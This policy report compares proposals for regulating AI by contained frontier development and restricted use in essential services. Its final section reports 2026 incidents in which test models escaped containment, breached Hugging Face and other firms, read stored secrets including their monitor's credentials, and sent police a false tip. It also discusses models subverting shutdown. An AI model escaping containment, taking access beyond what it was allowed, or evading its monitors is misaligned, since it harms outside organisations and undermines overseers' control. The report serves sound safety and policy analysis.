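# Two-tier regulation of AI: contained frontier development and restricted use in essential services

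## What would a two-tier regime allow and forbid?

A two-tier regime for artificial intelligence (AI) has one set of rules for building the most capable AI models and another for using AI in essential services, such as power, water, health care and public benefits. The development tier allows companies to continue building frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached, as long as they keep the models isolated and supervised. The use tier bars or limits AI decisions in essential services, whatever the model's capability.

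In the development tier, a company may train a model of any size and test it for any ability, including dangerous ones, but only in a contained environment, meaning computers with no connection to outside systems. It may not give the model internet access or release it to customers. A strict version would also forbid internal deployment, which means using the model for real work inside the company.

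A regulator needs a way to tell which models the rules cover. Capability is awkward to use because people often learn what a system can do only after they have trained it, or even deployed it, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. Governments have therefore used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a stand-in. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives two examples of thresholds, 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Such thresholds spare most firms, since few can afford training runs of that size, but compute is only a rough proxy for capability. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It could outperform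 many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a California bill of that year. They would rather apply the rules to companies, for instance to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A development tier could use either a compute threshold or a company-based one.

The use tier would apply to any program that makes decisions in an essential service, such as refusing someone a loan or shutting a valve at a waterworks, whether the program is a frontier model or a small one trained on a few thousand past cases. A strict version would forbid AI from making these decisions. A milder version would require a person to examine the AI's output, with the power to reject it, before it takes effect. Under either version, the waterworks could still use AI to translate its leaflets. Some governments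 already ban particular uses of AI. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites an Illinois ban on AI therapy chatbots and several cities' bans on police use of facial recognition. A use tier would extend this approach from single uses to whole kinds of service.

| | Essential service | Other service |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier model** | *Example:* a newly trained model that could run the control room of a power grid. *Rule:* both tiers apply. The developer keeps the model contained, and even after release the grid operator may not let it decide. | *Example:* the same model writing code for a games studio. *Rule:* the development tier applies during training and testing. After release, neither tier applies. |
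| **Ordinary model** | *Example:* a credit-scoring program that refuses loans. *Rule:* the use tier applies. A person must make or review the decision. | *Example:* a spam filter. *Rule:* neither tier applies, only general law. |

The top-right cell has a gap. Once a company releases a frontier model for everyday use, the model is no longer contained, and a customer who writes games with it is not using it in an essential service. Neither tier then covers what may be the most capable system anyone can buy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) identifies a similar gap in existing rules, whose capability thresholds determine what developers must do as capability rises but do little to determine who downstream may obtain it.

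Closing the gap requires a further rule on release, because without one a developer could keep a model in strict isolation during development and then sell it to anyone. The rule might require a model to pass tests before it leaves containment, or limit who may have access to it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has outlined a scheme with separate requirements for training, such as a safety plan approved beforehand, and for deployment, such as a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough).

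### The reasoning behind the design

A capable model can do harm only if it also has a path to act, such as a network connection, a user with bad intentions, or control of a valve or a bank account. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts convened at Oxford, makes a similar argument that capability tests alone do not establish how great a threat a system is, because the threat also depends on who uses it and in what surroundings. If serious harm requires both capability and a path, removing either one prevents it. A two-tier regime would therefore allow capability to grow in containment, where the path is closed, and would keep the path closed in essential services, where the stakes are highest, by forbidding AI to make decisions there.

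This is a good argument, but the design doesn't block every path to harm. A ban on AI in a utility's control room stops the utility from handing control to a model, but it doesn't stop a criminal abroad from using a released model to break into that control room. The lack of a rule on release therefore matters for essential services as well as for games studios.

Risks can also arise at the developer, before a model is released. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that uses its own powerful model to make money on the financial markets, so that the model acts in the world without being released. They also argue that some of the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, would arise during training, and that users would have little ability to detect them afterwards. This is the best reason for having a development tier as well as a use tier.

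### Two meanings of "sandbox"

Engineers call a contained environment a sandbox. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives several definitions, one of which is a controlled environment that keeps potentially malicious software from accessing any system resources except those it is authorised to use. A program inside typically cannot reach the file system or the network.

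In the legal sense, a sandbox, or regulatory sandbox, is a programme in which a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), studies suggest that such programmes have reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment in financial technology, and regulators have also run them in transport, energy, telecommunications and health. In the process described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, firms apply and explain why they would be a good fit, the regulator usually groups them into cohorts, often of four to twenty, and testing lasts from three months to two years.

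A minister who promises to put frontier AI "in a sandbox" could mean a contained environment, which keeps a model away from the world, or a regulatory sandbox, which may bring it into the world early. The AI Act's definition of a regulatory sandbox, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes testing "where appropriate in real-world conditions". For example, a hospital in a regulatory sandbox might try out diagnostic software on real patients while the regulator watches, even though the software is not contained.

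### Two meanings of "essential services"

In infrastructure law, "essential service" refers to a service that society needs to keep running. The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 defines it as one "crucial for the maintenance of vital societal functions", or of economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. Discrimination and consumer laws deal with whether a particular person gets the service. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, covered AI decisions that could materially affect a consumer's access to services such as banking, insurance and health care, or the terms of those services.

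Health care is an essential service in the infrastructure sense, because hospitals need a steady supply of electricity and oxygen, and in the access sense, because insurers decide whether to pay for operations. Everybody notices when a power grid goes down, but a faulty rule for granting benefits reaches one claimant at a time, and each may suppose that the mistake affects only them. A use tier that borrowed its scope from infrastructure law would tend to miss this second kind of failure, even in the sectors it listed. A law that protects a bank from disruption, for example, does not cover how the bank treats its customers.

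The official lists of critical sectors also differ. The EU directive has 11 sectors, and *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, has 16. Both include energy, transport, finance, health, water, food and government. The American list has separate headings for chemicals, dams, critical manufacturing, the defence industry, emergency services and commercial facilities. The European list has a heading for space and separates drinking water from waste water. The directive also gave each member state until 17 July 2026 to identify the critical organisations within its sectors, using criteria such as how many people rely on them and whether alternatives exist.

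The United States ran into trouble when it went below that level. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and by then included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco had entered its light rail system as a single asset, while New York had entered individual subway stations. A later, stricter list had 1,404 assets in May 2021. Partly because of these problems, policy has moved towards protecting functions, such as a steady supply of electricity, instead of cataloguing objects. A use tier should probably also name functions ("balancing supply and demand on the grid", "deciding a claim for benefits"), because a list of companies would cover a water company's use of AI to write leaflets as well as its use of AI to control valves.

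Some cases would still be unclear. In September 2026, *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* (Brown, Brown and White, 2026) still described it as a challenge for American organisations to determine whether they belong to one of the 16 sectors. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for many developers, does not currently count as critical infrastructure under EU law.

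### Risk tiers

In "two-tier regime", a tier is a part of the rulebook, but the field also uses "risk tier" to mean a category that sets in advance which duties apply to AI at a given level of risk. Caputo and colleagues define risk tiers by expected harm, with responses that range from filtering a model's output to halting development. Setting duties in advance matters because it commits a company to a response before it has a finished product it wants to sell.

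In practice, companies and legislators also sort AI by capability or by use, and the resulting tiers can differ widely. Suppose a bakery writes its invoices with a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Sorting by capability puts the model in a high tier whatever it is used for, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks of this sort for their own models. Sorting by use puts invoicing in the lowest tier whichever model does it, and the EU AI Act's categories for AI systems mostly follow this approach. Expected harm depends on how many skilled attackers could get hold of the model, how well defended their targets are, and how bad a break-in would be. It can change while the model and its use stay the same, for example when somebody discovers a new way past the model's safeguards.

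Ideally, regulators would measure expected harm. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, then decide how much risk to accept. In Caputo and colleagues' illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance not. For some AI risks, above all the risk that people lose control of a system, there are no reliable estimates. The memo therefore recommends using numbers where they exist, scenarios where they do not, and capability tiers as a last resort. Capability tests are simpler to run, but they show only the minimum a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if discovering a dangerous property triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for it.

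A two-tier regime classifies AI systems by capability in one tier and by use in the other, without estimating expected harm. This makes it easier to apply than a true risk calculation, but also cruder. For example, a hospital triage program that has performed well for ten years would face the same rule as one that went on sale last week.

### What the design assumes

The case for the regime rests on three assumptions:

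1. Containment holds. A model does not get out of its environment, and nobody steals it.
2. Legislators can list the essential services, without leaving out ones that matter or sweeping in petting zoos.
3. A regulator can recognise an AI decision when one occurs.

HB 1709 suggests that the last of these is more than a formality. The bill defined a decision as anything that could materially affect a person's access to a service or opportunity, or its terms, so it also covered small choices made before the final one. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a small business that advertises a job on social media. Because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, the business would plausibly have had to write an impact assessment for posting it. A definition limited to the final step would be too narrow, because a benefits office could leave every part of a claim to AI, have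 an official click "approve", and report that a human had made the decision.

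## Who has proposed rules of this kind, and how do they differ?

Those who have proposed parts of a two-tier regime include an investor, a campaign group, five Dartmouth students and two members of Congress. Most proposed only one part, and they disagree about whether a government can restrain frontier development at all.

### A sealed site for frontier development

Hogarth (2023) described an early version of the development tier in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, published in the Financial Times in April 2023. In a thought experiment called the Island, anyone trying to build "God-like AI", Hogarth's term for a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, would have to work in a highly secure facility with no network link to the outside. The law would forbid such attempts anywhere else, and a system could be sold "off-island" only once it was provably safe.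 Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and held a small stake in Anthropic.

Hogarth drew an analogy with how biology is regulated. Gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus to study how it might become more dangerous, operates under strict international rules, and authorities have at times halted it after laboratory accidents. New drugs are regulated more lightly, and a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them onto the market after clinical trials. Hogarth would treat the most advanced AI like the viruses and narrowly useful AI like the drugs. His essay therefore describes two regimes, but under the second, regulators would test products without restricting where they are used. A benefits office could buy a narrow program that had passed its trials and let it decide every claim.

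Hogarth's precedent was CERN, the intergovernmental physics laboratory near Geneva, which does its research without a profit motive. The comparison is loose, since CERN publishes its results and an island would hold files that many people would like to steal. Others have still developed the idea. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants to merge frontier AI efforts into a single project that is highly secure and transparent. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European version controlled by its member countries, which would at first be EU and neighbouring states, along with trusted partners such as Britain and Canada.

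A development tier requires less than this. Companies could keep their own laboratories and compete with each other, as long as each contained its models.

James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the island idea soon after Hogarth published it. He wrote in *Rules for Robots* that in practice it might look like the sandbox in the draft EU AI Act. He argued that sandboxes make sense where regulation is already heavy, because they relieve firms of some of it, but that where there is little regulation, they add costs and leave consumers with fewer options. Broughel confuses two meanings of "sandbox", since the Island would be a contained environment and not a regulatory sandbox. His objection about costs still applies, though, because an island would certainly delay products.

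Broughel makes two better arguments elsewhere in the paper. A ban or pause restrains the firms that obey it and may give an advantage to anyone who doesn't, such as North Korea or a gang of hackers. Licensing also tends to protect large companies from small firms and open-source developers, because large companies can afford the paperwork and have more influence over the regulator. Both criticisms would apply to a development tier, though the second matters less at the frontier, where small firms can't afford the training runs anyway.

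Broughel prefers "resilience" by default, which means relying on markets and the wealth they create to cope with harms as they appear. He compares it with prevention in a table of eight scenarios, and rates resilience better in four and roughly equal in the other four. But this result follows from his choice of scenarios. In two of the four that favour resilience, human-level AI is impossible or harmless, and in the other two prevention can't work. Where the danger is real and prevention is feasible, he rates the two roughly equal. Broughel also accepts strict controls for harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, such as those from software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He disagrees with Hogarth mostly about the evidence. In 2023 he saw little sign of such a danger from AI in general and expected some warning before a catastrophe.

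### Duties that rise with capability

The Island has a single threshold, and a developer has to guess when it is about to cross it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) replaces it with five risk tiers, RT0 to RT4. The first four depend on how many of three properties a system has to a high degree:

- **Autonomy:** it carries out tasks of many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify.
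- **Generality:** it has a wide scope, does things nobody specifically trained it to do, and can learn new tasks. GPT-4 qualifies.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to do this across a broad range of tasks.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RT0** | Strong in none | Nothing | Nothing |
| **RT1** | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
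| **RT2** | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Authorities approve the company's assessment that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| **RT3** | Strong in all three | A national authority approves a safety and security plan | Authorities certify a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including controllability and a kill switch nobody can remove |
| **RT4** | More than 10^27 FLOP for training, or 10^20 FLOP/s for inference | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

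Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and inference means running a finished model. The training cap is 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. At full speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips perform about 10^20 operations a second and would reach the cap in about 116 days. The inference cap is harder to interpret. If regulators added up every copy of a popular model, a company could exceed the cap by attracting customers, without making the model more capable.

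The institute scored three systems itself. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, outdoes any human at its one task but is neither general nor autonomous, so it belongs in RT1. OpenAI's GPT-3 also belongs in RT1, because it was very general but inaccurate and poor at reasoning. OpenAI's o3 combines generality with expert-level reasoning, which puts it in RT2. A leading agent of late 2026 has both of those properties and can also work for hours on a software project with hardly any supervision. This autonomy is the third property, so the agent belongs in RT3. Its developer would need an approved plan before training it and a formal proof before selling it. A rule for RT3 applied mostly to future systems in February 2025, but by the end of 2026 it would cover products that people use at work every day.

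Counting properties is simple but gives some odd results. The institute lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play board and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts it in RT2 beside o3. More seriously, a credit-scoring program that judges borrowers as well as an expert loan officer counts as intelligent and needs an audit, while one that judges them badly may score zero and face no requirements, even though it poses a greater risk to the bank's customers. The standards amount to a development tier with a rule on release, and they have no use tier.

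Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, gave the fuller argument a month later in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He argues that the combination of the three properties would allow machines to replace people wholesale and escape their control, and that systems without the combination can be very powerful and still remain tools. Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable for harm, even if they had not been careless. The compute caps would be enforced through hardware. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could track the chips through the supply chain and require built-in limits, similar to the security features in phones.

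### What a formal proof would have to show

RT3's requirement for a formal proof is the most demanding in these proposals. A formal proof is a computer-checkable chain of logical steps showing that a program meets a written specification on every input the specification covers. The Future of Life Institute expected AI to make such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic and Theorem produced formal proofs in October 2026, but these were about ordinary software, and a frontier model is a neural network.

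The difference matters because engineers of ordinary software can say exactly what they want to rule out. For example, they can define a memory error as the program reading or writing somewhere it shouldn't, and then follow every line of code that handles memory.

RT3 would require proof that a system will never resist being turned off. A neural network's weights are known numbers, so in principle its behaviour can be analysed mathematically. But someone would first have to define "resist" in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. A model could resist by disabling a switch or by persuading an engineer to delay the shutdown, and a definition that covered persuasion would have to exclude honest advice to delay. The proof would then have to cover billions of weights and every conversation the model might have.

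To get around the problem, the institute suggests that an AI system write ordinary, checkable code that does what a network has learned to do, and that companies deploy the code instead of the network. This may work for a narrow task such as controlling a pump, but it is only a hope for a model that can discuss contract law and repair a database. Unless it succeeds, RT3 is in effect a ban on selling the most capable agents, and Hogarth's condition that a system be "provably safe" would keep every system on the island. The new proofs may be more useful for containment, since the software that isolates a model is ordinary software. A regulator could reasonably ask for proofs of parts of it, although they wouldn't help if somebody misconfigured it.

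### Regulating use and leaving development free

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Verma, Salha and fellow Dartmouth students proposed a US Agency for Artificial Intelligence that would certify systems before deployment, much as the FDA approves drugs. Companies and universities could develop any system without permission. The students chose to regulate deployment but not development to address the concern that regulation would slow innovation or weaken the United States against its competitors.

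Their three tiers are based on what a system is used for. The lowest covers chatbots and writing assistants, where the main duty is to disclose what the system is and where it fails. The middle tier covers hiring, credit, housing, insurance and public benefits. Developers would have to test for bias and pass an annual independent audit, a human would have to oversee final decisions, and the people affected would have a right to an explanation or an appeal. The highest tier, which includes medical diagnosis, facial recognition by police and autonomous weapons, adds review by a board whose members come from fields as different as engineering and philosophy.

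The middle tier closely resembles the milder version of a use tier. It covers people's access to essential services. The examples don't include power or water, but the highest tier is meant for sectors where a failure could threaten life, so a grid controller would presumably fall under it. The students are unclear about which systems the board would review. In their summary, it reviews only systems in the highest tier, but in the proposal itself it evaluates every system before certification, which would include note-taking apps.

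A larger difficulty is that one model can have many uses. Suppose a developer obtains a lowest-tier certificate for a chat assistant, and a housing office then starts using it to rank applicants. The same product now belongs in the middle tier. The agency would notice only if it monitored users as well as products, and the proposal has it monitor all users only in the highest tier. The proposal also doesn't regulate development, so a company could train a dangerous model on machines connected to the internet, and the agency would have no say until the company wanted to deploy it.

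Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US Under Secretary for Science, makes the same distinction between use and development. Governments can and already do regulate the domestic use of AI, for example in lending or medical diagnosis. Koonin (2026) does not dispute this in *Regulating AI Development*, but he argues that development is different for three reasons.

First, inspectors have little to look for. Enriching uranium takes large plants and rare materials, but a data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. Second, countries abandon agreements they find too burdensome, as they have on greenhouse gases, and AI brings military power as well as wealth. An authoritarian state could secretly ignore a treaty that open democracies would visibly follow. Third, restraint means giving up better cancer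 diagnosis and faster drug discovery, so doctors, farmers and many others would press to end it.

Koonin and Aguirre disagree on the first point. Aguirre thinks governments can supervise the few companies that make the chips, while Koonin argues that chips are sold openly and anyone can read the methods. They disagree partly because they have different sizes of model in mind. Koonin's example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on rented cloud computers. A training run near the Future of Life Institute's cap would use something like 100,000 chips for months and draw more than 100 megawatts of power, as much as a small city. Inspectors could find a site like that, though they might still struggle to tell what its computers were doing. Koonin's argument is therefore weaker against a tier that covers only the largest runs than against a general ban on dangerous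 AI, but it gets stronger as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less computing.

His other two reasons apply less strongly to a development tier than to a ban, because the tier allows research to continue. They still carry some weight, since a contained model can't be used to diagnose cancer, and its developer can't earn back the cost of training until the model is released.

Koonin would require frontier laboratories in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body inspect the records in confidence. He compares this body to a bank examiner, who stays in constant contact with a bank and can demand changes before a problem becomes a crisis. He rejects requiring approval before a model's release. He would also fund the defense of critical infrastructure against attacks that use AI, because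 he assumes somebody will build dangerous models whatever the US government does.

### A pause, then approval

Koonin wrote that public opposition to AI in the United States was overwhelmingly about how people use it, not whether the country should lead in developing it. Three months later, in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill about AI development. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts that, over the preceding summer, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. These incidents were arguably the kind of warning that Broughel had said would come first.

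*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had written its rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers of advanced systems would then need federal approval before deploying them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Courts could dissolve a company that broke the rules and send individuals to prison for up to 20 years.

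The ban depends on what counts as superintelligence, which the sponsors have described in two ways. Their summary includes any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary's wording is much broader and might cover o3, which the Future of Life Institute credited with expert-level performance across a broad range of tasks in February 2025. The new agency would then have to supervise the destruction of a model that was well over a year old when the bill appeared.

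During the pause, the bill would stop the work that a development tier permits. Afterwards, the bill would be more like a development tier, since the agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and decide on their release. But the agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, while a development tier would let a company keep a model with such capabilities in isolation and study it. This would be useful because researchers who hope to find out why models subvert shutdown commands need a model that does it.

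Companies usually benefit when a regulator is slow to start work, but a pause of this kind would also give them a reason to want it running quickly, because they would have to wait until it opened. However, a government could prolong the pause indefinitely by neglecting the agency, whether or not the danger justified it.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Opponents of sweeping restrictions argue that China would keep developing AI anyway. Sanders answers that the two countries could negotiate, as Reagan and Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons, but Koonin's doubts about verification apply fully to such an agreement. The sponsors' summary has no rules for AI in essential services, so the bill would not change whether a program that wrongly refused people benefits was legal, unless the program was advanced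 enough to need approval.

### Giving critical sectors the strongest models

A use tier would stop power companies and banks from handing decisions to AI. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Toh and Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation, would instead give vetted organisations access to frontier models and withhold them from the general public. Its main examples are finance, aviation, defence and critical infrastructure. These organisations would use the models through hosted services that check identities, log every use and can cut off access. Students and the public would get deliberately limited models that anyone may download. Researchers and most businesses would get something in between, with checks that tighten as capability rises.

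A regulator would score each system from 1 to 3 on capability, on autonomy, on the consequences of failure in its field, and on its intended use and safety record. The highest score decides the tier:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

For example, a simple program for running a waterworks might score 1 for capability and 2 for autonomy. Because it operates critical infrastructure, it scores 3 on the other two measures, so T = max{1, 2, 3, 3} = 3, and it gets the same controls as a frontier model. This formula might also cover the credit-scoring program that the Future of Life Institute's count leaves out, since lending is part of finance. The model also includes a capability ceiling above which nobody should build a system.

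The case for controlled access is that a developer can monitor, update or withdraw a model it hosts, but can't do so for copies of the weights that people have downloaded. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. They admit that their scheme would leave fewer people in control of AI capability, that weights leak, and that some developers would publish theirs anyway.

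Identity checks and logs defend against malicious users but do much less to prevent a model's bad decisions. If a vetted grid operator lets a model balance the network and it makes a mistake, the log will show what happened only after the power has failed. A use tier addresses this case but not the criminal who has a released model, so controlled access and a use tier could work together. A water company, for example, might have vetted access to a frontier model to look for weaknesses in its own software, while a person kept control of the valves. Controlled access would also supply the rule on release that the two tiers lack.

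### How the proposals compare

None of these proposals contains both tiers in full. Hogarth proposes two regimes, but the second tests products and would not keep AI out of any service. The Dartmouth students would protect people who apply for credit or benefits, but they deliberately leave AI development unrestricted. The two-tier regime combines parts of separate proposals, and in some cases the people who proposed them reject each other's parts.

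| Proposal | Trigger | What it forbids | Who decides | Tier present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth, 2023 | An attempt to build superintelligent AI | Building it outside a secure site, or selling it before it is provably safe | Possibly an intergovernmental body | Development |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Number of strong properties, or compute | Exceeding the compute caps, or deploying without the required guarantees | National authorities, with international agreement to lift the caps | Development, with a release rule |
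| Verma and colleagues, 2026 | Harm that a particular use could cause | Deploying without a certificate; final decisions on credit or benefits without human oversight | A new federal agency and its review board | Use, in the milder version |
| Koonin, 2026 | Running a frontier laboratory in the United States | No development or release in advance, but laboratories must keep records open to inspection | A designated government body | Neither in full; inspects developers and accepts existing rules on use |
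| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Advanced AI or superintelligence | Superintelligence permanently; advanced development during the pause; later, deployment without approval | A new cabinet-level agency | Development, with a release rule |
| *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026 | Highest score on four measures | Building above a capability ceiling; public release of frontier weights; access without vetting | National AI safety institutes or a standards body | Neither in full; supplies a release rule and a ceiling |

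## Can frontier development be kept inside a contained environment?

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations' computers during tests that should not have touched any real systems. A contained development tier depends on preventing such break-ins, so these incidents are the best evidence so far on whether one could work.

### What the rules would cover

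A development tier would need rules on network connections, staff access, the model's weights, monitoring, and the authority to stop a run.

Network isolation has to cut a model off from the developer's other systems as well as from the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, since a closed connection may have been reopened. A stricter option is an air gap, which physically separates the data centre from the internet. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler says that research teams would then have to work at data centres around the world, and doubts that the extra security would be worth it.

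The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model, so a developer has to limit who can access them. It also has to limit who can use versions without the usual safeguards, because a malicious employee could use one against outsiders, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Anthropic has cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default.

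Nobody can read everything that thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) do, so developers use software to look for suspicious activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. An alert is useful only if somebody has the authority to act on it. In August 2026, OpenAI told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. Engineers therefore don't have to prove that something is wrong before interrupting an expensive run.

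### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI adopted the 30-minute rule after a test that its staff had chosen not to stop. The company was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The models got out of their contained environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. The dates below come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

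| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue. |
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose AI was responsible. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the breach affected its own data. |
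| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible. |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility. |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its findings. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, publish a separate analysis. |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Much of this took 13 hours or less, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account on another service. Adler compares the incident to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people on the ground.

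OpenAI's agents also read 956 stored secrets on the company's own internal systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. A monitoring tool is much less useful if the models it tracks can get its credentials, so containment has to protect the monitoring system as well as the outside world.

The attack peaked two weeks after the June 27 alert and about six weeks after the first sighting. If OpenAI had stopped the test during that time, it would probably have prevented the breach. The company accepts only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its monitoring worked in June to the extent that the alert reached a person, but that person made the wrong decision.

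### Faults at a testing vendor

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its model Claude had broken into real systems in six of them. The six runs made up three incidents at three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and contacted the organisations on July 27. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

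In the most serious incident, Claude obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company.

All three incidents involved test environments run by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did, so it had no barrier to break through.

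On August 5, Meta said that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test, again because of a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular told Reuters (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026) that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed, and that it did not involve a "sandbox escape". Meta has promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026), but did not name the hacked company at the time.

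Vendors can offer developers a wider range of tests and an independent view of a model, but a vendor that works for several developers can expose all of them to the same fault. Each side may also assume the other has checked the connection. Anthropic had spent the spring tightening its own security, and says this work missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Inspecting only developers would probably miss them too, so the development tier should also cover vendors.

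### Incidents that companies kept quiet

Outsiders know about most of these cases only because the companies chose to disclose them. The software developer Willison (2026) recounts that Google found three similar intrusions by its models in July but said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked about them in September. Google's explanation was that the models had caused no harm and had stopped once they determined that the targets were real. That may be true, but nobody outside the company could check it while the incidents were secret.

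Congressman Casar, who co-sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, wrote to Anthropic on September 2 (Casar, 2026). He complained that the company had withheld its logs and had not said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their permitted environments over the past year. He noted that the April incident had gone undetected for about three months, and he saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it.

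More cases emerged in October. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* describes how, during an automated test in July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic told the police about it in October, and they called the delay unacceptable. On the day Anthropic published the case, the White House said it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents.

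### What OpenAI changed

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI also isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions and put its largest planned training run on hold.

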